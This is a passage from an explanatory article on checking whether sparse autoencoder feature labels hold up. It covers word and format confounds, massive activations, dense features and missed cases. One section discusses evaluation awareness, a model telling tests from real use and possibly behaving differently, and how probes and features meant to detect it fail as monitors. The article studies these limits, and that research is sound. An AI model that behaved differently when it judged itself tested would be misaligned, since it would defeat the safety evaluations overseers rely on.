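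The test also measures only whether the words are enough to activate the feature. Suppose a feature fires on "wait" and fires more strongly when the writer really does change their approach. Inserting "wait" into a recipe would activate the feature, so it would count as token-driven even though its activation partly depends on the reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features.

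### Token concentration

Token concentration is a quicker check that requires no insertion. It is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. A value near 1 means that the feature fires almost only on a few words. Ma and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as high dependency, and by this standard between 30% and 78% of the candidates in each main configuration depend heavily on a few tokens.

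They also use concentration to choose layers. In Gemma-3-4B, concentration is lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, so the middle layers are the best place to look for features that don't just detect words. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which the top tokens of reasoning-related features shift by layer 30 towards markers of discourse and control flow, a class that includes "if", "then" and "so". It interprets these words as the structure of multi-step reasoning, but a detector for connecting words would have the same top tokens.

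Measuring concentration is a poor substitute for inserting words. Across the 14 main configurations, average concentration correlates slightly negatively with the share of token-driven features (about −0.2). This average is higher for General Inquiry than for mathematics at all seven layers, but the share of token-driven features is lower at five of them.

A feature can have a high concentration even when inserting its top token has little effect, probably because some features fire only within set phrases. One of the General Inquiry features fires on the word "I", but only within "First, I need to". Its concentration is very high because nearly all of its activation falls on that one token, but inserting "I" alone does little. A feature that only detects mathematical symbols might have a low concentration because its activation is spread over hundreds of them. A high concentration can also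 be harmless, since a feature that correctly represents negation would fire on a short list of words too.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

In the main experiments, 364 of the 1,400 candidates were context-dependent, meaning that no strategy had a clear effect on them. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in all, with a procedure they call LLM-guided falsification. The procedure uses Gemini 3 Pro, and each round has three steps.

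1. Gemini sees the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts with the activation on each token. It proposes a pattern that the feature may be detecting.
2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrases strongly activating reasoning texts five times, keeping the content but avoiding the pattern.
3. A program runs all ten texts through the model under study and records the feature's highest activation on each.

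Let M be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if its activation is above half of M. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is below a twentieth of M. If M is 600, a false positive has an activation above 300 and a false negative has one below 30. Activations in between count as neither, so a paraphrase that halves the activation is not evidence against the feature. But M comes from a single text, and one extreme value makes false positives harder to find and false negatives easier to find.

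The search stops after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then reviews the evidence and gives a verdict. It judged none of the 248 features genuine and called 236 of them confounds with high confidence. It also found no genuine features among another 126 from the three additional models and the alternative rankings. Most searches ended within two rounds, but the paper's figures for this cover 153 features, and the paper doesn't explain why that number differs from 248.

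Ma and colleagues publish the counterexamples for 20 features of Gemma-3-4B. Gemini explains about half of the features as some form of first-person planning phrase. The "First, I need to" feature fires on text where someone cores an apple or looks for a suitcase. Another feature responds to formal words for breaking things down, such as "categorize" and "thoroughly". It fires on a corporate safety manual but not on a plan to split a big task "into smaller bits". The missing activation on the plan is good evidence against the label "breaking a problem into parts", because the plan describes doing that in plainer words.

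Other counterexamples are less convincing. The paper's definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, yet one "non-reasoning" text describes someone working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. Many people would call that reasoning. One supposed false negative is a paraphrase that only lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. The original text may have contained reasoning, but the paraphrase doesn't, so a feature that detects reasoning should not activate on it. Gemini both wrote these texts and gave the final verdict, so its criteria for reasoning determined the outcome. Anyone who uses this procedure should have a person read the counterexamples before accepting the verdict.

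Even valid counterexamples only prove that exceptions exist. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, the search might produce three false positives for a feature that is correct on 95% of natural text. That would be enough to reject it as a strict reasoning feature, but not as a useful detector. Because no feature passed, it is also unclear whether a genuine reasoning feature would. Testing a feature with a known meaning, perhaps from a synthetic SAE, would have helped check this.

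### Why sparsity might favour a fixed word

Ma and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about sparse codes. It treats the activation on a reasoning text as the sum of a fixed cue and a varied part:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents the cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to another. Its average squared length is 1, spread evenly over n other directions. Each of its coordinates in h therefore has a standard deviation of b/√n, which shrinks as n grows.

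The dictionary W already contains all these directions, at right angles to each other. The code z minimises ‖h − W z‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term is the sparsity penalty on the sum of the absolute values. Because of the right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate x:

minimise (x − z)² + λ|z|

For x larger than λ/2, setting the derivative to zero gives z = x − λ/2. The penalty shrinks every coordinate larger than λ/2 in size by that amount and sets the rest to zero.

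The cue is a single large coordinate, so it loses λ/2 however many other directions there are. The varied part consists of many small coordinates, and more of them fall below the cut-off as n grows. In standard deviations, the cut-off is u = λ√n / (2b). The theorem puts a limit on the share of the varied part's squared length that survives in the code:

surviving share ≤ 2φ(u)/u

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With λ/b = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.1b. The last column of the table uses the exact expression from the proof, 2[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

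| Directions in the varied part | Standard deviation of each | u | Upper bound on surviving share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1b | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05b | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.033b | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as strong as the varied part (a = b), it shrinks from b to 0.9b in every row and keeps 81% of its squared length. With 900 directions, the code therefore preserves the word "wait" but almost nothing that distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another. A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. With K = 10 and 900 directions, they keep at most 19% of the varied part, but they keep the cue whenever it is among the ten largest. Neither result covers JumpReLU SAEs.

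The theorem is correct for this model, but the model is a large simplification. A real dictionary has overlapping directions that training has to find, and a real encoder only approximates the best code. The most important assumption is that the varied part spreads evenly over all its directions. If each reasoning step instead used just one of the 900 directions at full strength b, the code would subtract 0.1b and keep 81% of it, exactly as for the cue. So the theorem describes what happens if reasoning is diffuse in the activations, but it provides no evidence that reasoning is diffuse. Ma and colleagues call the analysis stylised and say it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

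### Reasoning outside single features

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested whether the amount of text an SAE encodes at once makes a difference. A standard SAE encodes the activation at one token, while their Mean-Chunk SAE encodes the average activation over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained both kinds on Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the same dictionary size and the same average limit of 128 active features per code. After they removed the cue words from texts with backtracking (dropping a plan and trying another), Mean-Chunk still detected backtracking in 66% of these texts, compared with under 5% for the two token-level SAEs.

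Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain why token-level features follow words. Encoding one token at a time also seems to matter. The result may still fit the theorem, since averaging over a passage probably cancels out some of the variation in wording. The 66% is recall, the share of true cases found, so a feature that fired on everything would score 100%. Interpreting it also requires the false positive rate on texts that contain the cue words but no backtracking.

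The model may also represent reasoning in a form that no single SAE feature captures. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, divided written solutions into eight operations, such as recalling a formula or breaking down a problem, and trained linear classifiers to recognise them from the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B, these classifiers had an average ROC-AUC of 0.937 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best classifier given only the words reached 0.849, and one given only the position in the solution reached 0.718. On passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, the activation classifiers still reached 0.919.

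These controls reduce the role of single words but don't rule out set phrases, because the word-based classifiers ignored word order. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-5 assigned them, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages. Even so, Jeong and colleagues give a reason to read the 248 failures narrowly. The failures are evidence against individual features that researchers chose by contrast and labelled "reasoning". As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the model may still represent reasoning across many features at once.

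### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also tested whether amplifying features would make the model reason better. For each of the top three candidate features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, they added twice the feature's highest recorded activation along its decoder direction. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

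| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these results "minimal changes" in their abstract and "little effect" in their lay summary. These descriptions fit feature 578 but not the other two, which cut GPQA accuracy by 24 and 18 points. The AIME results are less certain, because a fall from eight correct answers out of 30 to three could be chance.

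GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing. The amplified model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. Without a comparison that adds a random direction of the same size, we can't tell whether these features matter for answering science questions or whether any change this large would damage the model.

Better scores wouldn't have confirmed the label either, because a word cue alone can raise them. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with "wait" improved accuracy on AIME-style problems. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) deliberately selects features that make strategy keywords more likely, keeps those that control the output best, and reports an accuracy gain of 7 percentage points. Whether the model needs such a feature is a separate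 question. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that for function words, the answer often depends on the type of SAE.

### A procedure for one feature

Anyone with access to the model and its SAE can run the word test on a single feature. The version below adds a removal step and the control words that Ma and colleagues left out.

1. **List the top tokens.** Average the feature's activation over every occurrence of each token, and ignore tokens that occur fewer than five times. Keep the top ten, along with the top two- and three-token phrases. Set aside some activating texts for step 4.
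2. **Insert them into unrelated text.** Put three of the tokens into each of about 500 texts that lack the concept, at the front in some and in the middle in others. Record the highest activation, and whether it falls on an inserted token.
3. **Insert control tokens.** Use the same texts and positions, but replace each top token with one of similar frequency and the same part of speech that doesn't activate the feature. For "wait", the control could be another common verb, such as "walk".
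4. **Remove the top tokens from activating text.** Use the texts from step 1, and check that they still express the concept afterwards. As a control, remove the same number of other words from copies of the same texts.
5. **Compare the results with the controls.** The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination.

| Inserting the top tokens | Removing the top tokens | Likely interpretation |
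|---|---|---|
| Raises activation more than the controls | Activation collapses | The feature detects these words, and the label should name them |
| Raises activation more than the controls | Activation mostly remains | The words are one trigger among several |
| No more effect than the controls | Activation collapses | The words matter only within a phrase or context, so longer phrases are the next thing to insert |
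| No more effect than the controls | Activation mostly remains | These words don't explain the feature, but layout, position or other wording still might |

If the control tokens raise activation as much as the top tokens do, the feature is reacting to the insertion itself, and steps 2 and 3 provide no evidence about the words. With 500 texts on each side, even a d of about 0.12 is statistically significant, so it helps to compare the insertion effect with the d that made the feature a candidate. If that d was 0.9 and inserting the top tokens gives a d only 0.2 higher than inserting the controls, most of the difference in activation between reasoning and other text is still unexplained.

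## Checking for formatting and position cues

A feature that still fires without its top words may be responding to another spurious cue, such as layout, length or position. These can correlate with a concept as closely as vocabulary does, and inserting a few words into ordinary text barely changes them.

| Cue | How it can stand in for a concept |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice layout | Exam questions have lettered options, so a feature for the options can look like one for scientific knowledge |
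| Question-and-answer scaffolding | Markers such as "Problem:" and "Answer:" accompany mathematics in many datasets |
| Chat-template tokens | Special tokens that separate a user's message from the model's reply may occur in only one of two corpora |
| Punctuation and line breaks | Step-by-step answers contain more lists and blank lines than encyclopedia articles |
| Length | A longer text gives any feature more chances to fire |
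| Position in the text | Conclusions come late, so a feature that grows with distance from the start can look like one for concluding |

Formatting and position cues are hard to spot in highlighted examples. Attention layers carry information about layout to other tokens, so a feature can respond to a multiple-choice format while firing on an ordinary noun in the question.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much a prompt's presentation affects feature activations at an unchanged token. They changed 1,000 English prompts in six ways, including adding irrelevant context, putting the request in a format wrapper and editing the punctuation. They recorded each feature's activation at the same place in the request before and after each change. In all 27 SAEs they tested, across eight language models, new contexts and wrappers shifted the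 features more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. This ranking is unsurprising, since a wrapper changes more text than a comma does. Mei and Ma didn't examine feature labels, and some of the features that shifted may correctly represent format.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and possibly to behave differently in the two. If models have it, good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of good behaviour after release. Researchers look for an internal signal of it using SAE features or a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

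Evaluation prompts tend to be benchmark questions in a fixed layout, while deployment prompts (those from real use) tend to be casual messages. A feature that detects benchmark layout would therefore separate the two almost perfectly, and a researcher who compared only these two kinds of prompts would probably label it "being evaluated".

### Crossing format with context

The two-by-two design separates format from context by using all four combinations of them, including the two that are rare in practice. Suppose a feature labelled "being evaluated" has these mean activations, which are invented:

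| | Test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Casual format | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The usual comparison takes benchmark questions in a test and casual messages in deployment. The difference is 8.0 − 0.5 = 7.5, which looks like strong evidence for the label. The crossed design estimates the effect of each factor with the other held fixed:

format effect = [(8.0 − 0.8) + (7.5 − 0.5)] / 2 = 7.1

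context effect = [(8.0 − 7.5) + (0.8 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.4

The two effects always add up to the difference found in the usual comparison, here 7.1 + 0.4 = 7.5. Treating that whole difference as the effect of the context therefore includes the effect of the format too. "Benchmark format" is the better label for this feature.

Looking at the four cells separately is still useful, because the averages can hide an interaction. If a feature had a mean activation of 8.0 on benchmark questions in a test and zero in the other three cells, both effects would be 4.0, even though neither the format nor the context alone would activate it.

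Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test questions in benchmark format came from the standard benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT requests as benchmark questions to produce deployment prompts in benchmark format, and used opening lines from the dialogue benchmark MuTual as casual test prompts.

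One probe was trained on only the two natural cells, and another on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts in each cell that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

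The first probe's classifications follow the format in every column. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets, whose medians were originally 248 and 113 characters. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as evaluation when they had an academic tone but no benchmark layout.

The second row is weaker evidence that the other probe detects a test. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the test prompts from published benchmarks, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. Crossing format with context doesn't rule this out, because it removes only the format confound and leaves any other difference between the sources in place. Devbunova also ran the probe on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and it classified none of them as evaluation.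 Devbunova concludes that such probes aren't general safety monitors. But these prompts also come from tests, so the result also casts doubt on whether the probe had learned what tests have in common.

### Evaluation features in Gemma-3-1B

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe an exploratory search for evaluation features in an SAE for Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. They first computed a probe direction, the difference between the model's average activations in test and deployment contexts. They then measured the cosine between this direction and each SAE feature's direction, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

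The highest cosine between any feature and the probe direction was 0.198. This is probably more than chance, since the highest cosine among 16,384 random directions in the model's 1,152-dimensional residual stream would be about 0.12. But a feature with a cosine of 0.198 accounts for only about 4% of the probe direction's squared length, so no single feature comes close to capturing the whole signal.

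Nayan and colleagues also ranked features by how much their average activation differed between test and deployment prompts. Most of the features with large differences were linked to vocabulary tokens that were formatting artefacts rather than words about testing. Among the features closest to the probe direction, those on the test side were linked to digits and capital letters, and those on the deployment side to fragments of multilingual text. The one interpretable exception was feature 15800, whose top tokens were "Statements" and words for assertion or statement in Hindi and Spanish.

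They also report the average activation on Devbunova's prompts for three features that were more active on test prompts. The last two columns below are calculated from those averages using the formulas from the invented example.

| Feature | Test, benchmark | Deployment, benchmark | Test, casual | Deployment, casual | Format effect | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 34.9 | 33.3 | 49.3 | 44.1 | −12.6 | +3.4 |
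| 547 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 44.6 | 13.8 | −27.1 | +14.9 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.0 | +6.5 | +4.8 |

The format effect is larger than the context effect for all three features. For features 134 and 547, the two effects have opposite signs, so comparing only the two natural cells would have made them look like deployment features.

Feature 547 has the largest context effect, but tone might account for it. Rewriting the casual deployment requests in a formal tone raised its average from 13.8 to 46.6, slightly above the 44.6 for casual test prompts. Based on a few highlighted prompts, Nayan and colleagues describe this feature as responding to question-and-answer scaffolding. That description fits poorly with its averages of 1.6 and 2.7 in the benchmark format, which contains that scaffolding.

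Feature 15800 is active mainly in one cell, the original benchmark questions. Rewritten requests in the same format barely activate it, so neither format nor context is enough to activate it. It may detect a type of MMLU question that asks whether "Statement 1" and "Statement 2" are true.

### A signal that no single feature captures

The model may still have a representation of being tested despite these results. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on questions about whether the model is in testing or deployment, then tested it on altered versions of held-out questions. The alterations reduced the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's ROC-AUC stayed at 0.98 or above. A probe can therefore still detect a dense signal, spread over many of the model's dimensions, after changes to the prompt that disrupt the model's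 answers.

It is less clear what this shows about format, because the altered versions in the probe experiment only added text before or after the question, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. The question itself was unchanged, so the probe could still use any layout cue in it. Nayan and colleagues also had a set of neutral paraphrases, which would have been a harder test, but their probe table doesn't include it.

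The two-by-two prompts provide the closest evidence for the model with the SAE. A probe trained on other data separated test from deployment with a ROC-AUC of 0.745 at the best layer of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, but its average over all layers was 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. Choosing the best of 25 layers after seeing the results inflates the first number. The result is still a reason to suspect that the activations hold some information about context that no single feature captures.

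An SAE can spread such information over many features or lose it in the reconstruction error. So, as with the reasoning features, a candidate feature's failure is evidence only against that feature's label.

### Massive activations

Many models have massive activations at the first position in a text. These are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector, and they occur at a few token positions. They are often nearly the same whatever the text is about. The affected tokens become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention from other tokens.

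Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect on SAEs in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE has to rebuild this component to get a low reconstruction error, but it can do so in many ways. Say that PC1 is the horizontal axis, the SAE has to rebuild the vector (60, 0), and two of its features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). An activation of 50 on each gives

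50 × (0.6, 0.8) + 50 × (0.6, −0.8) = (30, 40) + (30, −40) = (60, 0)

The vertical parts cancel. Features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) could rebuild the same vector with an activation of 37.5 each, so the training data don't determine which pair the SAE learns. Removing one feature of the first pair leaves (30, −40). The large vertical error is unrelated to the text, but it makes the feature look very important in an ablation test.

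This is roughly what Delisle and Tan found. They trained several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random seed, and counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The features that together reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of the active dictionary, but they take up many of the top places in the ranking in the worst-affected models. The two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is less dominant, don't have this problem.

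Explanations get worse too. Delisle and Tan scored explanations of the 100 most important features in each of eight models. For Pythia-1.4B, the average ROC-AUC was 0.551, hardly better than guessing. They then trained a new SAE on activations with PC1 removed, adding PC1 back only to the output, and the average for its top 100 features was 0.732. When they swapped the explainer and scorer, the average rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Scores rose in both arrangements for GPT-2, all three Pythia models tested and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The scores before and after are for different features, so the gain comes from selecting features that are easier to explain and doesn't mean that any existing label improved.

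Good reconstruction scores don't rule the problem out. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is about

(unexplained share of the total) / (1 − w)

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. A researcher who can't retrain an SAE can exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, this removed less than 4% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred in other runs.

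### Features that fire on many tokens

Most SAE features fire on a tiny fraction of tokens, but some fire on 10–50% of them. These dense features are especially hard to label from their strongest examples, because those examples are an even smaller share of what activates them than they are for other features.

Researchers disagree about whether dense features are artefacts of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that in every GPT-2 small SAE inspected, the two densest features tracked position, with one activating more strongly later in the text and the other earlier. The ten densest features often included pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the less dense feature in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that these pairs result from a failure of optimisation, with one feature cancelling spurious activations of the other.

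Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue the opposite. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. The dense signal therefore comes from the model, though this doesn't establish that each dense feature has its own meaning.

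Sun and colleagues found several types of dense feature, including some that track position. They correlated each feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, and called it a position feature if the absolute value of any correlation was above 0.4. Adding artificial line breaks didn't affect the paragraph features, so they weren't just tracking line breaks.

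Other dense features seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for its buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified these features and asked a language model which of the pair's examples the resulting text resembled. The model rated the answer unclear in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Someone who saw only the casino text could give these features precise labels that would be useless for other texts.

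The two sides are easier to reconcile if we consider the whole space that dense features span rather than single features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that dense features in SAEs trained from different seeds span the same space but differ individually. Sun and colleagues also allow that dense features may together span the model's real signals without individually matching them, and say that they have explained fewer than half of the dense features. A label on a single dense feature therefore needs more support than usual, starting with a check that the feature recurs in a second SAE.

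### Running the checks

Reformatting shows whether a feature needs a particular layout. The researcher changes the presentation of texts that activate the feature but keeps their content, for instance by turning a list into prose, deleting option letters or putting an unrelated paragraph in front. Measuring the activation at the same word each time avoids confusing a change in the feature with a change in the text. If the activation falls only in the versions without option letters, the letters are probably the cue. To separate consistent shifts from noise, Mei and Ma require a feature to respond repeatedly and mostly in one direction. With five versions and a threshold of 0.8 for each requirement, the activation must move the same way in at least four. They then confirm the result on new versions. In their tests of the 27 SAEs, the selected features moved in the expected direction on 95%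 of these, compared with 76% for random features from the same candidates.

Transplanting the format tests the reverse: whether the layout can activate the feature without the concept. It resembles the word test, but with a template instead of inserted words. Devbunova first sorted the user requests by type, so that the rewriting model only turned suitable ones into benchmark questions. The instructions for multiple-choice questions asked for exactly four options, no explanation, and no hint about the right answer or about a test, but some rewrites still contained filled-in answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation; afterwards, it classified 94–95% that way. A small flaw in the rewriting can hide much of a format effect, so someone should read a sample of the rewrites.

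Both corpora should use the same chat template, or neither should use one. Otherwise, a feature that fires only on template tokens will separate the corpora perfectly. The researcher can also mask special tokens, including those in the template, and the first position by ignoring feature activations there, then rank the features again. If a feature drops out of the ranking, it ranked highly because of its activations at those positions. For massive activations, masking the first position may not be enough. Delisle and Tan found that masking it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Masked template tokens also remain in the model's input, so they can still affect other tokens through attention. To test for this, the researcher can run the model again without the template.

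A useful baseline for these checks is a classifier that uses only surface properties of a prompt, such as its length, number of line breaks, share of digits and presence of lettered options, and not its words. If this classifier separates test prompts from deployment prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.95, a feature's score of 0.93 on the same prompts is no evidence that the feature tracks anything beyond those properties. Nayan and colleagues list baselines of this kind among their methods but give no scores for them, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their prompts was in surface properties.

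The researcher can also use the same classifier to make fairer comparisons, by grouping prompts that it rates as equally test-like and checking whether the feature still separates test from deployment prompts within each group. If hardly any group contains both kinds of prompt, the researcher can't tell from this dataset and has to create the missing combinations by rewriting prompts. A second classifier, trained to predict the feature's activation from surface properties, shows what the feature may be responding to. If its predictions are nearly perfect, the properties with the most weight are good candidates for a new label.

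## Checking paraphrases, languages and missed cases

An explainer reads only texts on which the feature activates. It can describe what those texts share, but it sees no examples where the concept is present and the feature does not activate. Removing words or changing the layout reveals some of these missed cases, but only those that depend on a cue somebody suspected.

Missed cases matter most when someone uses a feature as a monitor, for instance to flag harmful requests to a chatbot. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are harmful, and a feature activates on 400 of these and on 20 harmless ones. About 95% of the activating messages are harmful, so "harmful requests" would be a reasonable explanation, but the feature would miss 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages. A standard scoring test probably wouldn't reveal this. If the test mixes the 420 activating messages with 420 random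 non-activating ones, only two or three of the non-activating ones will be harmful, and a scorer that recognises harm perfectly will be right 97% of the time.

The missing quantity is sensitivity, the share of concept-bearing texts on which the feature fires:

sensitivity = (concept-bearing texts on which the feature fires) / (all concept-bearing texts)

In the example it is 40%. Work on classifiers calls this recall, but the word has a different meaning in explanation scores. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, report an average recall of 0.64 for their explanations. Their recall is the share of activating texts that a scorer recognised from the explanation, and it does not cover texts that did not activate the feature.

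*SynthSAEBench* (2026) can compute a feature's recall directly because its synthetic data come with a list of the true features. With a real model, researchers first have to find texts that contain the concept, without using the feature to find them.

### Generating similar texts

One option is to have a language model write texts that fit the label. But if the feature doesn't activate on them, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They collect 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask GPT-4.1-mini for new texts that keep what the excerpts have in common and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic description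 to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to descriptions that were too general.

They tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance explains few of these, since a feature that fires on 90% of such texts would fire on half or fewer in only about one in 600 tests. The correlation between explanation score and sensitivity (the share of new texts a feature fires on) was 0.24, so the explanation score is a poor guide to how much a feature misses.

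Some texts may have failed to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them badly. To check, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. A smaller problem is that in some generated texts, the words meant to activate the feature appear near the very start, which leaves the model little context. This may account for three of the eight well-explained features that scored zero.

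Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, and the decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested. These averages exclude any feature that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened its examples. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, including the rare ones that people build large dictionaries to find.

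A high score also applies only to the kinds of text tested. If all 15 excerpts are blunt requests in English, the new texts will be too, so a feature that misses polite requests or requests in Russian can still score 1.0.

### Competition for active slots

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, propose a cause for some of the misses in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k features with the highest encoder scores. Suppose k is 3 and the top four scores are 9.10, 6.00, 2.02 and 2.00. The third feature gets the last slot. If a paraphrase changes its score to 2.01 and the fourth feature's score to 2.03, the third feature drops out, even though the evidence for it has hardly changed. (Feature absorption, where a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, is another cause of silence.)

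One study used GPT-2 small to measure feature sensitivity, which is how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on its paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and people reviewed them. The study compared SAEs trained with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. For rare features, defined as those firing on 0.5–5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size changed it by only about 0.02. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would tend to favor one whose rare features are less reliable.

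The distance between a feature's score and the cut-off predicted which features would drop out. The rate was 94% among the eighth of cases closest to the cut-off and 0.6% among the eighth furthest above it. But Huang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a JumpReLU SAE, where features have their own thresholds and don't compete for slots. The rate there fell from 62% near the threshold to 1.5% far above it. Weak activations seem to be fragile in both designs, and a larger k lets in more of them, which could explain much of the effect of k without competition.

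The proposed repair adds a penalty during training. For each feature i that fires on a text x, with paraphrase x′, the penalty is

λ · max(0, γ − [a_i(x′) − B(x′)])

Here a_i(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cut-off. The penalty is zero when a_i(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least the margin γ. On 1,712 pairs not used to design the repair, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

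Part of the GPT-2 gain may come from features firing more often in general. In a separate measurement, the repair raised the share of rare features that still fired on the right paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that fired on a paraphrase of some other text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The repair therefore only slightly improved how well the features distinguished the two.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, but the two tests cover different cases. They found that sensitivity falls with dictionary size and rises with the number of active features (k). Tian and colleagues mostly imitate texts that activate a feature strongly, and they average over all the features that pass their filters. The GPT-2 test includes texts on which a feature barely fires, and its decline with k is for rare features.

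### The Serbian study

Paraphrases within one language can't show whether a label holds in another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script to the other without loss, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same. Hindi and Urdu make a weaker test because their vocabularies differ and their scripts don't map cleanly onto each other (*One Language, Two Scripts*, 2026).

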